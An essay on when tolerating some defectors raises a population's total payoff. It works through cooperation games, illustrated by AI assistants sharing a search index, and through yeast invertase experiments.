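# When tolerating some defectors makes a population of agents better off

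## What it means for a population to be better off with defectors

In game theory and evolutionary biology, an agent cooperates when it gives something up to benefit others, and defects when it withholds that contribution. Most research on cooperation is about what increases it, such as kinship, repeated dealings, reputation or punishment. This research is usually based on the assumption that a population does best when every member cooperates. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found this assumption in theory, modelling and policy, and reported a yeast culture for which it is false. There is less research on when else it fails.

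A population can be better off with some defectors. Suppose that 100 AI assistants, each working for a different user, share a search index. In any hour when at least 50 of them spend some computing time cleaning up the index, all 100 get two units of benefit from it, whether or not they helped. If fewer than 50 help, the index is unusable and nobody benefits. Each assistant that helps does one less unit of work for its own user.

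| Assistants doing upkeep | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | – | 200 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 250 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 100 |

The payoffs come from a threshold game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), played by strategies that language models wrote. Everyone benefits if enough members contribute, and further contributions add nothing. If every assistant helps maintain the index, 50 units are wasted. Having 49 helpers, one too few, is worse than having none, because those 49 contribute to an index that nobody can use.

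### The terms

An assistant that does upkeep is a cooperator. One that does none is a defector, whatever the reason. It may be selfish, badly configured, or rightly confident that the others will do enough. Only defectors that still enjoy the benefit others produce are free-riders. *Developmental Patterns in Cooperative Contexts*, a study of how children respond to non-cooperators, separates free-riding from self-reliance, which means solving a shared problem privately with one's own resources. An assistant that kept its own copy of the index and ignored the shared one would be a self-reliant defector. If nobody does upkeep, all 100 assistants are defectors but none is a free-rider, because there is no benefit to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the same point about collectively produced goods in general.

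A rule-breaker is an agent that violates an explicit instruction or rule. The word "cheating" often covers both rule-breaking and free-riding; *Validity of an Instrument to Detect Cheating* cites definitions on which a cheat breaks a social rule, takes a benefit without giving something in return, or both. But an agent can easily do one without the other. An assistant that does no upkeep because its operator never mentioned it defects without breaking any rule. If an assistant is told to stay away from the index but cleans it anyway, it breaks a rule by cooperating.

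The clean index is roughly a public good, which economists define as a good that is non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as a paradigm case. The index fits the definition only roughly because heavy traffic would slow it for everyone. It would then be closer to a fish stock, which is open to all but shrinks with use.

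Welfare is the population's total payoff minus whatever is spent on enforcing cooperation. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) subtract this spending whether it comes from members who punish defectors or from an outside institution. If the index's operator spends 60 units on monitoring and this gets all 100 assistants to do upkeep, for a total payoff of 200, welfare is 140.

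The best mix is the share of cooperators at which welfare is highest, which for the index is one half. The stable mix is the share to which selection, imitation or self-interest returns the population after a small disturbance. For the index, the stable mix depends on how the assistants decide whether to change roles. Suppose each one changes only if it would earn more by doing so. With exactly 50 doing upkeep, a helper that quits sees its payoff fall from 2 to 1, and an idler that joins sees its payoff fall from 3 to 2, so nobody changes. If a helper fails by accident, any idler gains by taking its place, so the best mix is also stable.

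That reasoning requires each assistant to know how many others will help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a parallel case, in which a voter doesn't know how many comrades will turn out and may conclude that one more vote will be either futile or unnecessary.

Now suppose instead that users copy the set-up of whoever earns more, a process known as payoff-based imitation. At the best mix, idlers earn 3 and helpers earn 2, so some helper's user switches and the index fails. Idlers still earn one unit more than helpers after that, so users keep switching until no helpers remain. The population then earns a total of 100, half of what it would earn under full cooperation.

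### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory starts from a smaller game. In the version in the encyclopedia's entry on public goods, Bob and Sally each decide whether to pay for a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If both contribute, they split the cost. If only one does, that person pays all of it and the other listens for free. Bob's payoff comes first in each cell.

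| | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob contributes** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Bob does not** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call the payoffs R, the reward for mutual cooperation (25); S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (−50); T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (100); and P, the punishment for mutual defection (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Bob and Sally each earn more by not contributing, whatever the other does, so if both are self-interested, they get 0 each instead of the 25 each they could have had.

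The pair's total payoff is 50 if both contribute, 50 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A lone free-rider doesn't lower the total, because the station costs 150 whoever pays; free-riding just shifts 75 units from one player to the other. In Han and colleagues' models, where R is 1, S is −1, T is 2 and P is 0, full cooperation is best for the pair, since the total falls from 2 to 1 to 0 as defections are added. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, but how much harm a lone defector does to the group depends on how S + T compares with 2R.

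In the public goods game, the standard many-player version, welfare is highest when everyone cooperates. Willis and colleagues use a form that doubles each contribution and shares it equally among all the players. In a group of 100, a contributor gives up one unit and each member receives 0.02, for a total of two, so every additional cooperator raises total welfare by one unit, including the hundredth. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a game of this type with groups of three language-model agents, and welfare is again highest when all contribute. On the shared index, by contrast, the fifty-first helper gives up one unit and adds nothing. Over-cooperation means contributing beyond the point where further contributions raise welfare.

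### Four different claims

Someone who holds that a population is better off with some defectors in it may mean any of these:

- The best mix contains defectors. Twenty volunteers turn up for a job that needs ten, and the other ten would have done more good at home.
- The stable mix does better than full cooperation. Five flatmates settle into a pattern where the two who most mind the dirt do the cleaning, and the household as a whole is happier than if all five cleaned every day.
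- Removing the last defectors costs more than they do harm. A bus company could catch every fare-dodger by putting an inspector on every bus, at many times the price of the lost fares.
- Defectors bring an indirect benefit. A village with an occasional thief keeps locking its doors, and loses less when a gang comes through.

The claim about the stable mix is stronger than the claim about the best mix. If a population that has settled down with some defectors does better than it would under full cooperation, then full cooperation can't be the best mix. But the best mix can contain defectors even when the stable mix is worse than full cooperation. The index's best mix is half defectors, yet imitation brings the population to a total of 100, when full cooperation would have yielded 200. The presence of defectors in that population's best mix is therefore no reason to leave defectors alone.

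The claim about removal costs can hold even where both of those fail. In the public goods game, each defector lowers the group's welfare by one unit. Getting the last five to cooperate would therefore add five units, and if the surveillance needed to do it uses up twenty, the group should stop at 95 cooperators. (Since welfare is net of enforcement costs, one could say that this group's best mix contains defectors too. To keep the claims distinct, "the best mix contains defectors" should mean that they would belong there even if enforcement were free.) These five defectors do nothing useful for the group, and the case for tolerating them disappears once the surveillance uses fewer than five units. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the free rider problem, penalties for non-contribution exchange one free-rider problem for a more tolerable one, because policing uses up resources that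 willing contributors would have saved. *Cooperation versus social welfare* (2025), a review of evolutionary mechanisms for cooperation, concludes from such hidden costs that interventions should aim at welfare and not at cooperation alone.

An indirect benefit is the hardest of the four to establish. Defectors do harm immediately and any benefit comes later, so a test has to remove them and wait to see whether the population becomes worse off. Even if it does, real defectors may not be necessary. For example, regular burglary drills might keep people locking their doors as well as real thieves do.

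### Defection or division of labour

One objection is that if a group does better when some members hold back, then holding back is their contribution, and "defector" is the wrong word for them. MacLean and colleagues raise a version of this objection to their own terminology, noting that enzyme production is hard to see as cooperation once additional producers lower everyone's fitness. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, a plain-language companion to the yeast paper, adds that a slacker in one context may contribute to society in another.

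The phenomenon in the objection is real, and biologists call it division of labour. *Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms* (Liu, West and Cooper, 2021) defines it as cooperating individuals specialising in different tasks, to the benefit of all involved. In the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, some cells secrete protein-digesting enzymes and others don't, and random fluctuations inside each cell determine which do. In filamentous cyanobacteria, by contrast, signals between cells help determine which of them become sterile nitrogen-fixers.

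At any single moment, a population that divides labour looks just like one that harbours cheats, since in both some members produce the good and others do not. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, treat these as two very different reasons why not every cell cooperates, and consider it important to tell them apart. Their basic laboratory test for cheating compares a producing strain with a non-producing one, first separately and then mixed. If the non-producer is a cheat, it should grow worse than the producer when the two are separate but better when they are mixed, because it can then use the good the producer makes. To test for division of labour, one would look for a task that the non-producers perform and the producers depend on.

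The idle assistants on the shared index have no such task. They spend the spare unit on their own users, so the helpers get none of it, and they finish one unit ahead. They are defectors, even though the group would gain nothing if they worked. Defectors who do better than cooperators tend to multiply, whereas specialists whose interests match the group's have no reason to multiply beyond the number required. Anyone who mistakes defectors for specialists will therefore expect a mix to last when it won't. The line between the two is not always sharp. In Liu and colleagues' models, coordinated division of labour becomes less likely to evolve as group members become less related, because their interests no longer coincide.

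The definition of defection that fits these cases is withholding a contribution, whatever effect that has. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024) defines cheating in much the same way. A cheat contributes less than its partner and benefits disproportionately from what the partner does, but the partner need not end up worse off in absolute terms.

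*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* uses a rival definition, proposed by Jones and colleagues, that counts a change as cheating only if it raises the actor's fitness above average and pushes the partner's below average. This definition is useful, and in many of the paper's simulations no change could do both, so cheating was impossible. But it makes whether an act counts as cheating depend on the outcome. An assistant that skips upkeep harms nobody if 70 others do it, but the same assistant wrecks the index if only 49 others do. Whether defectors ever help a group should be settled by evidence, and a definition that requires harm would partly settle it in advance.

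Cooperation also needs a careful definition. West and Griffin require that natural selection favour the trait at least partly because it benefits others. This excludes by-products, so elephants do not cooperate with the beetles that live on their dung. For software, the simpler test is whether the agent gives something up. An assistant whose ordinary work happens to leave the index tidy has given up nothing, so it hasn't cooperated.

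### Whose payoffs count

Whether a population is "better off" with defectors depends on whose welfare is counted. Many disease-causing bacteria rely on cooperation to grow and do damage, and West and Griffin describe attempts to treat infections by introducing cheats, which helps the patient by harming the bacterial population. Similarly, the encyclopedia's entry on free riding describes climate change as a free-rider problem among nations, which persist through time, but not among the individuals now alive, since the old and rich can pass most of the burden to people who come later. Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers whose competing downloads took some small code-hosting sites offline. Counting only the welfare of the crawlers' operators would leave out the sites' owners and visitors.

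Even with the population fixed, a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. When the shared index goes from 100 helpers to 50, no assistant does worse, since those still helping get 2, as before, and the rest go up to 3. When Sally stops paying for the radio station, the total also doesn't fall, but Bob loses 75 and ends at −50, below the 0 he would have had if neither had paid. That makes Sally a foul-dealer, a term the encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit for a defector who leaves cooperators worse off than if everyone had defected. Pettit's main example is someone who stays armed when everyone else disarms.

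Welfare as defined here leaves out fairness. According to the encyclopedia's entry on free riding, people can object to free riding even when it harms no one, because the free-rider takes a privilege while relying on others not to take it. The entry on the prisoner's dilemma allows that fairness might sometimes favour universal cooperation even where it produces less. In the index example, the users of 50 assistants would have grounds to complain, because they get 2 units every hour while the other users get 3. If the two halves took turns, the total would stay at 250 and every user would average 2.5.

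## Payoffs under which a mix beats full cooperation

Take a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play a two-player game once. If a share x of them cooperate, two cooperators meet in x² of the pairs, two defectors in (1 − x)², and one of each in the other 2x(1 − x). A mixed pair earns S + T between its two members. The mean payoff is therefore

W(x) = x²R + x(1 − x)(S + T) + (1 − x)²P.

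Under full cooperation everyone earns R. Subtracting W(x) from R and rearranging gives the shortfall of a mix:

R − W(x) = (1 − x)[(1 − x)(R − P) + x(2R − S − T)].

When R exceeds P, as it does in every game below, the best mix contains defectors exactly when S + T > 2R. If 2R is at least as large as S + T, the bracket is positive whenever there are defectors, so full cooperation beats every mix. If S + T is larger than 2R, the second term in the bracket is negative. The first term shrinks towards zero as defectors become rare, so with few enough defectors the whole bracket is negative and the mix beats full cooperation.

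A pair with one cooperator earns S + T in total and a pair with two earns 2R, so the best mix includes defectors when a second cooperator lowers the pair's total, that is, when S + T > 2R. The average payoff then peaks when the share of cooperators is x = (S + T − 2P) / 2(S + T − R − P).

A mix that beats full cooperation may not last. A prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 passes the test, and the population's average payoff is highest, at 3.25, when three-quarters of its members cooperate. But defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so selection takes this population to universal defection and a payoff of 1.

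The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma around 1980, excluded such payoffs by requiring 2R > S + T. Without that rule, two players can do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. With the payoffs above, they would average 4 a round instead of 3. The rule makes sense for studying how mutual cooperation arises, since it ensures that mutual cooperation is worth reaching. But it also means that no population in the model can do better than full cooperation, so work that adopts it has no bearing on whether defectors can help.

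### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Clearing the road is worth b to each driver and takes c in labour, which they split equally if both shovel. So R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. When b > c, T > R > S > P, and a driver whose partner stays in the car does best to shovel. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, point out that the same formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when c lies between b and 2b. Bob and Sally's radio station, with b = 100 and c = 150, was an example.

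In the standard snowdrift game, S + T and 2R both equal 2b − c, so the game fails the test. Clearing the road takes total effort c whether one driver shovels or both do, and both drivers get b either way. But in a population, some defectors will meet each other and stay stuck, so MacLean and colleagues find that the mean payoff is highest when everyone cooperates.

Under the standard payoffs, a population with a few defectors does almost as well as one in which everyone cooperates. The mean payoff is R[1 − (1 − x)²], where x is the share of drivers who shovel. If a tenth of the drivers never shovel, only one pair in a hundred stays stuck, and the mean payoff falls by 1%. A small change to the payoffs is enough to make the mix better than full cooperation.

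With b = 4 and c = 2, the payoffs are R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0. Suppose T rises to 5, perhaps because the idle driver arrives less tired, which is worth something only if the road is open. Then S + T is 7, which is more than 2R = 6. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, the mean payoff is 7x − 4x², which peaks at 3.0625 when x = 7/8, compared with 3 under full cooperation. The gain is about 2%, and it is easily lost, because the population does worse than under full cooperation if fewer than three-quarters cooperate.

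If its members copy success, the population will end up with more defectors than the best mix. At that mix a cooperator averages 2.875 and a defector 4.375, so cooperators have an incentive to switch. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) gives the stable share of cooperators in a large, well-mixed population as (P − S)/(R − S − T + P), which is one half for these payoffs. Cooperators and defectors then both earn 2.5, a sixth less than under full cooperation.

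With T at 4, the stable mix would have been two-thirds cooperators, earning 2.67. The extra unit for free-riders is why the best mix includes defectors, but it also attracts more of them than that mix contains, so the population earns less at its stable mix than it would have with T at 4.

*Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses these payoffs, with P at 0.2, to model organisms that live in habitat patches and reproduce in proportion to what they earn. By its equations, a patch of cooperators alone would level off at a population density of 3, while a patch at the stable mix of 47% cooperators would level off at about 2.47.

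Repeated encounters can reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (2019) adds players who copy their partner's last move. The old mix of unconditional cooperators and defectors remains stable. But if R is high enough and enough of the population starts as tit-for-tat players, who open by cooperating, the population ends up more cooperative, with a higher average payoff.

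### When the stable mix wins

The snowdrift result is an instance of a general rule. When agents move towards whichever strategy earns more, a stable mix beats full cooperation only if cooperators themselves earn more with some defectors around than with none. A mix is stable only if cooperators and defectors earn the same, because otherwise the shares would keep changing. The population's mean payoff is then what a cooperator earns, as it is under full cooperation.

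In a pairwise game where a fraction x of agents cooperate, a cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average. This is more than R only if S > R, meaning that a cooperator earns more against a defector than against another cooperator. The snowdrift game has R > S by definition, so agents in its stable mix always earn less than they would under full cooperation, however large T is.

One way to get S above R is for the shovellers to duplicate each other's work. With b = 4, c = 2 and T back at 4, we can vary the effort each driver puts in when both shovel.

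| Cost to each if both shovel | Mean payoff if everyone shovels | At the best mix | At the stable mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 (100% shovel) | 2.67 (67%) |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.57 (86%) | 2.29 (57%) |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 (75%) | 2 (50%) |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 (67%) | 1.78 (44%) |

If two people shovelling together duplicate any work, the best mix includes some defectors. The stable mix, however, only matches full cooperation when each shoveller puts in the full effort of 2, as if working alone. It beats full cooperation only when shovellers get in each other's way, so that clearing the road with help is harder for each of them than clearing it alone.

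That condition is demanding, but the yeast cultures in the next section may meet it. In the model that MacLean and colleagues fitted to those cultures, the stable mix does better than a culture of only producers.

### The volunteer's dilemma

According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), a linear public goods game is equivalent to each member playing a separate two-player game with every other member, at least in an unstructured population. Most group games cannot be reduced to two-player games in this way. The simplest of these extends the game in the third row of the table to any number of players.

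In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a group that gets a collective good if at least one member volunteers to provide it. Every member then gains U, and each volunteer loses K, which is less than U. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets zero. Full volunteering is wasteful because volunteers after the first add nothing. In a group of ten with U = 4 and K = 2, each member gets 2 if all volunteer, but an average of 3.8 if they draw lots for a single volunteer.

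Without a lottery or some other way to coordinate, the natural solution is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every member volunteers with the same probability and nobody gains by changing their own. Members will randomize only if volunteering and waiting have the same expected payoff. Volunteering always yields U − K, so everyone's expected payoff is U − K, the same as if they all volunteered.

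The probability of volunteering that produces this balance is 1 − (K/U)^(1/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the group. For the group of ten it is 7%, and in 46% of groups nobody volunteers. The members lose as much from the occasions when no one volunteers as they save by not volunteering needlessly. In a population of fixed volunteers and fixed free-riders that form groups at random, selection leads to the same share of volunteers and the same payoff.

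The best mix does much better, with an expected payoff of 3.29. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, gives Diekmann's formula for the probability of volunteering that would serve everyone best if all adopted it, 1 − (K/NU)^(1/(N − 1)), which is 28% here. This isn't an equilibrium, because anyone who expects the others to volunteer that often would rather not volunteer.

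Raub concludes that "cooperation by all" in this game should mean everyone volunteering with that best probability, and that using the phrase for everyone volunteering with certainty is misleading. There is a good case for this, since "cooperation" usually means what a group would agree to if it could. But full cooperation could then never be excessive, and the question of whether a group has too many contributors would need another name. Counting contributors as cooperators avoids this problem.

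The exact tie with full volunteering depends on everyone having the same costs. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, let costs differ and keep each member's cost private. As the group grows, every member's expected payoff approaches that of a member with the lowest possible cost, even where the chance that anyone volunteers falls. Any member can guarantee itself U minus its own cost by volunteering, so a member who declines must expect at least that much from waiting, and members with high costs expect strictly more. The population then does better than if everyone volunteered, because members with low costs do the work.

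This is an exception to the rule that a mix beats full cooperation only if cooperators gain from the presence of defectors. That rule applies to interchangeable agents whose payoffs selection has made equal. When agents differ, a mix can sort them into cooperators and defectors according to those differences.

If the volunteers split the cost, as in the snowdrift game, a group of N earns Nb − c in total whether one member shovels or all do. Payoff is lost only in groups where nobody shovels. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) notes that raising the stable share of cooperators in this N-person snowdrift game amounts to raising the average payoff. That share falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, according to *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* (Archetti and Scheuring, 2011), a review of the theory of public goods in biology.

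### Threshold games

The volunteer's dilemma needs one contributor, and the shared index needed 50 out of 100. What happens around the threshold is easier to follow in a smaller version of the shared index game. Ten agents each decide whether to contribute. If at least five do, all ten receive 2. Each agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1, whatever the others do.

If all ten agents contribute, the total is 20. With exactly five contributors it is 25, which is 20 in benefits plus the 5 that the non-contributors keep. With four it is 6, because no one receives the benefit and the six non-contributors keep 1 each. With none it is 10. Willis and colleagues point out that in games of this form, the best and worst outcomes are one contributor apart.

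A lasting mix can also beat full cooperation when agents choose their own best reply. Five contributors is an equilibrium for such agents, just as 50 helpers was for the index, because any agent that switches loses a unit. The contributors earn the same 2 as under full cooperation, and the others get all five units of the gain. Payoffs don't equalise, because each agent compares what it earns with what it would earn after switching and ignores what its neighbour earns.

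Whether the group reaches this mix depends on when its agents reconsider. If ten contributors reconsider one at a time, each of the first five gains by quitting and the sixth would lose, so the group stops at five contributors and a total of 25. If all ten reconsider at once, they all quit, because each would gain by quitting alone, and the total falls to 10. No agent then gains by being the first to contribute again. With four contributors, the outcome depends on who moves first, because a non-contributor would gain a unit by joining and a contributor, now earning nothing, would gain a unit by quitting.

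Payoff-based imitation destroys the equilibrium, as it did for the index. In the version Willis and colleagues use, an agent copies a randomly chosen peer with a probability that rises with the gap between their payoffs. Within a group, non-contributors always earn one unit more than contributors, so contributions gradually disappear. The group loses 19 units when the first contributor switches.

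Imitation could conceivably be kinder in a large population that keeps forming new groups at random, because contributors make it likelier that their own group succeeds. Archetti and Scheuring give the condition for this. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly four of the other nine agents contribute, which happens with probability

G(x) = 126x⁴(1 − x)⁵.

This peaks at only 0.26, when x is 4/9. Contributing therefore adds at most 0.52 to an agent's expected benefit, which is less than the cost of 1, so universal defection is the only stable state. In general, a stable mix requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be below the peak of G.

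If non-contributors keep only 0.2, agents give up less by contributing. Contributing then gives an agent a higher payoff than not contributing when between 23% and 67% of the population contributes. If the share of contributors starts above 23%, it moves to 67% and stays there, and if it starts lower, it falls to zero. The average total payoff per ten agents is 19.2 at the stable mix (67% contributors), 20.3 at the best mix (82%), and 20 under full cooperation.

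Archetti and Scheuring plot almost the same case and correctly observe that fitness at the stable mix is close to the maximum. Fitness under full cooperation is even closer. A stable mix can at most equal full cooperation in any game where an additional contributor never reduces the benefit to existing contributors and never raises their costs. Contributors in such a game are best off when everyone contributes, and in a stable mix everyone earns what a contributor earns. The main model in Archetti and Scheuring's review meets both conditions, because the benefit rises with the number of contributors and the cost to each stays the same or falls.

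Random grouping also changes the best mix. At a cost of 1, a group of ten does best with exactly five contributors. If half the population contributes and groups form at random, 38% of groups end up below the threshold, and the average total is 17.5, worse than the 20 from full cooperation. The best share of contributors is now 73%, which gives an average of 22.1. Part of the surplus above the threshold protects against groups falling short by chance. Groups can average the full 25 only if they can arrange to have exactly five contributors every time.

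A stable mix in a threshold game can also collapse permanently. Archetti and Scheuring describe a game with three players, two of whom must contribute. If the benefit is 8 and contributing costs 3, a population that starts with more than 25% contributing settles at a stable 75%. If the cost rises above 4, the stable mix disappears and contributions fall to zero. Lowering the cost to 3 again does not restore them, because a population of non-contributors is also stable.

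### Diminishing returns

With many shared goods, each contribution adds something, but less than the one before, and there is no sharp threshold. Suppose that in a group of ten, the first contribution produces 20 units, each further one produces 60% as much as the one before, and all ten members share the total equally. Each contributor gives up 1 unit.

| Contributor | Units added for the group | Contributor's own share |
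|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 2 |
| Second | 12 | 1.2 |
| Third | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Sixth | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| Seventh | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Tenth | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The group gains from a contribution as long as it adds more than 1 in total, which is true of the sixth but not the seventh. Welfare is 41.7 with six contributors and 39.7 with all ten, so full cooperation is over-cooperation, and the best mix contains four defectors. But a self-interested agent contributes only if its own share of the added benefit is more than 1, so contributions stop after the second, at a welfare of 30. If groups form at random and agents imitate the more successful, the stable share of contributors is 19%, and average group welfare is 25.

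In the example, the best mix includes defectors and there is also a stable mix, but the two have different causes. If each contribution produces 80% as much as the last instead of 60%, the tenth adds 2.68 units for a cost of 1, so full cooperation is best, with a welfare of 79.3. There is still a stable mix, with 37% contributing and a welfare of 50. Diminishing returns can therefore sustain a mix of cooperators and defectors even when full cooperation would give higher welfare. Archetti and Scheuring are too broad when they say that the optimum in public goods games lies at intermediate frequencies of cooperators. This is true of their threshold games but not of the second example, which uses parameters that they plot themselves.

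In all these examples the stable mix has too few cooperators. Both strategies earn the same at the stable point, so a single defector who switches to cooperating barely changes its own payoff, and if contributions help the others, the total rises. The best mix may well contain defectors, but a population driven by imitation or self-interest will usually contain more of them than the best mix does.

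Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020), in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons*, know of no linear public good in nature. Their examples of nonlinear ones include iron-scavenging molecules that bacteria release, lookouts for predators, and wolves hunting in packs. They conclude that cooperation can survive without kinship, repeated dealings or punishment if the burden on cooperators is small enough, and that free-riders can raise a group's average fitness, since a group in which everyone stands guard has no time to eat. Both conclusions follow from the theory, but it doesn't follow that the free-riders who persist are the ones who raise fitness, and Archetti and colleagues call the stable mix inefficient.

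Under imitation, a stable mix of interchangeable agents can beat full cooperation only if extra contributors harm those already contributing. Archetti and Scheuring mention this possibility in passing, citing an enzyme that becomes harmful when cells overproduce it. Games about crowding, in which agents compete for a road or a server with limited capacity, have a similar structure.

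## Experiments with yeast, bacteria and ants

Extra contributors can do this kind of harm in baker's yeast. The yeast grows best on glucose. When it has only sucrose (table sugar), most strains make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. The enzyme stays at the cell's surface, but most of the sugar it releases drifts away to other cells. About a tenth of strains make no invertase and can feed on the sugar their neighbours release.

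MacLean and colleagues worked with two strains that were identical except that one lacked the gene for invertase. To measure how much making the enzyme slows growth, they grew the strains together on scarce glucose, which makes producers switch invertase on even though there is no sucrose to split. The non-producers went through 4% more doublings than the producers. To measure the benefit, they grew each strain alone on plates of sucrose, where producers reached 0.56 doublings per hour and non-producers 0.46. The producers are therefore the cooperators and the non-producers the defectors.

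The non-producers can grow alone because yeast can also take in sucrose whole and split it inside the cell, though this is less efficient. They free-ride only when producers are nearby.

For the main experiment, MacLean and colleagues seeded sucrose plates with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% producers, let the cells grow until the sugar ran out, then washed them off and counted them. Every plate had the same amount of sugar, so a higher count meant the population had used it better. The count was highest on plates that began with a mix. Using a statistical test, they found that a curve fits the counts better than a straight line. A curve would also fit better if the counts levelled off without falling, so the evidence for a peak is the average counts themselves.

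### Why fewer producers gave more yeast

To find the cause of the peak, MacLean and colleagues modelled how the two strains take up and burn sugar. They took the rates from known biochemistry where they could and estimated the rest from simple growth experiments. The model reproduced the peak, even though they had included nothing to make defectors useful. They then changed one feature at a time and found three that the peak depends on.

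One reason a mixed population can do better is that yeast use sugar less efficiently when they have plenty of it. They grow fast but get less growth out of each unit of glucose. If every cell is a producer, the sucrose splits quickly into a lot of glucose, which the cells use inefficiently. If a fifth of the cells are non-producers, the glucose is less concentrated but lasts longer, so the same amount of sugar yields more cells. When the modellers removed this trade-off between speed and efficiency, a population of producers alone did best.

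The trade-off is very weak or absent when sugar is scarce, so they could test this in the laboratory. The advantage of a mix disappeared on plates with 0.01% sucrose instead of the usual 2%, as the model predicted, but returned at 0.1%.

The peak also depends on producers making invertase after it has stopped being useful. Yeast adjust their production to the glucose around them, not to the sucrose that remains to be split. In the model the sucrose runs out early, but producers go on making the enzyme for much of the remaining time, so a population with fewer producers wastes less. Halving the burden of making the enzyme, from 4% to 2%, removed the peak. So did letting production follow the sucrose level and stop when the sucrose was gone. The evidence for this condition comes from the model alone, since MacLean and colleagues saw no obvious way to make production in real yeast respond to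 the sucrose level.

The last condition is spatial structure. On a plate, cells stay where they land, so producers surrounded by other producers are exposed to the most glucose. In the model, perfect mixing gives every cell the same access to sugar, and a population of only producers does best. MacLean and colleagues tested this by growing the strains in vigorously shaken flasks and found no measurable advantage to combining them. This is weaker evidence than the sucrose test. Three repeats could have missed a small advantage, and shaking doesn't remove all structure, because the enzyme stays with the cell that made it.

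Removing any one of these features is enough, even though the others still cause waste, because producers also prevent waste. They turn sucrose, which yeast use poorly, into glucose, which yeast use better. A mix does best only if the harm from the last few producers outweighs this benefit. In these cultures it did so only narrowly, so a single change could reverse the result.

When two producers meet, each may gain less from the sugar and lose more by making the enzyme than the standard snowdrift game assumes. That lowers their payoff, R, and makes S + T > 2R more likely. MacLean and colleagues don't try to put numbers on this, because the gains and losses change with the share of producers and over the course of the experiment.

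### Where the shares settle

A plate that starts with the best mix may not keep it. In Arnold's *Cheating yeast help group*, a news report on the study, the biophysicist Jeff Gore cautions that the ratio of the two strains will change if they grow at different rates, and that one has to ask what the population will evolve into.

MacLean and colleagues measured how well producers did against non-producers at different starting shares, and found that producers did better the rarer they were. The two strains would grow equally fast at about 38% producers in the better-mixed cultures and about 46% in the poorly mixed ones. The model gave similar figures, 31–39% and 42–55%. The measured figures are estimates of the stable mix from single rounds of growth, and nobody followed the plates long enough to see whether the mix settled there.

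In the model, a population at its stable mix does better than one made up only of producers, though not as well as it would at the best mix. Producers also gain from non-producers, because they convert sugar into growth much more efficiently in a population with 20% non-producers than in one with none. Few results in this field are as favourable to defectors. But the comparison between the stable mix and full cooperation is a prediction, so it is less certain than the peak observed on the plates.

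Arnold also quotes the biologist Michael Travisano, who suggested that yeast populations may tolerate cheats because a mixed strategy benefits everyone. But non-producers would persist even without that benefit, because they outgrow producers whenever producers are common. MacLean and colleagues think competition between groups could also favour a mix, but they treat this as a separate effect.

The wild strains don't settle the matter either. Some researchers think these yeast lack invertase because they have adapted to places with little sucrose, not because they cheat, as Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) note in *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*.

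Ivana Gudelj, a co-author of the study, warned in the University of Bath's account of it that calling the strains "co-operators" and "cheats" could obscure what was happening, since adding another producer helps everybody only while producers are rare.

*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* gives an example of the word "cooperator" misleading researchers. Those who thought of invertase as a costly public good inferred that its producers, being cooperators, must always lose to non-producers, so they expected producers to die out in well-mixed cultures. Instead the two coexisted. A producer keeps about 1% of the glucose it releases, which gives it a considerable advantage when producers are rare and sucrose is the only food.

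### The same size, but easier to kill

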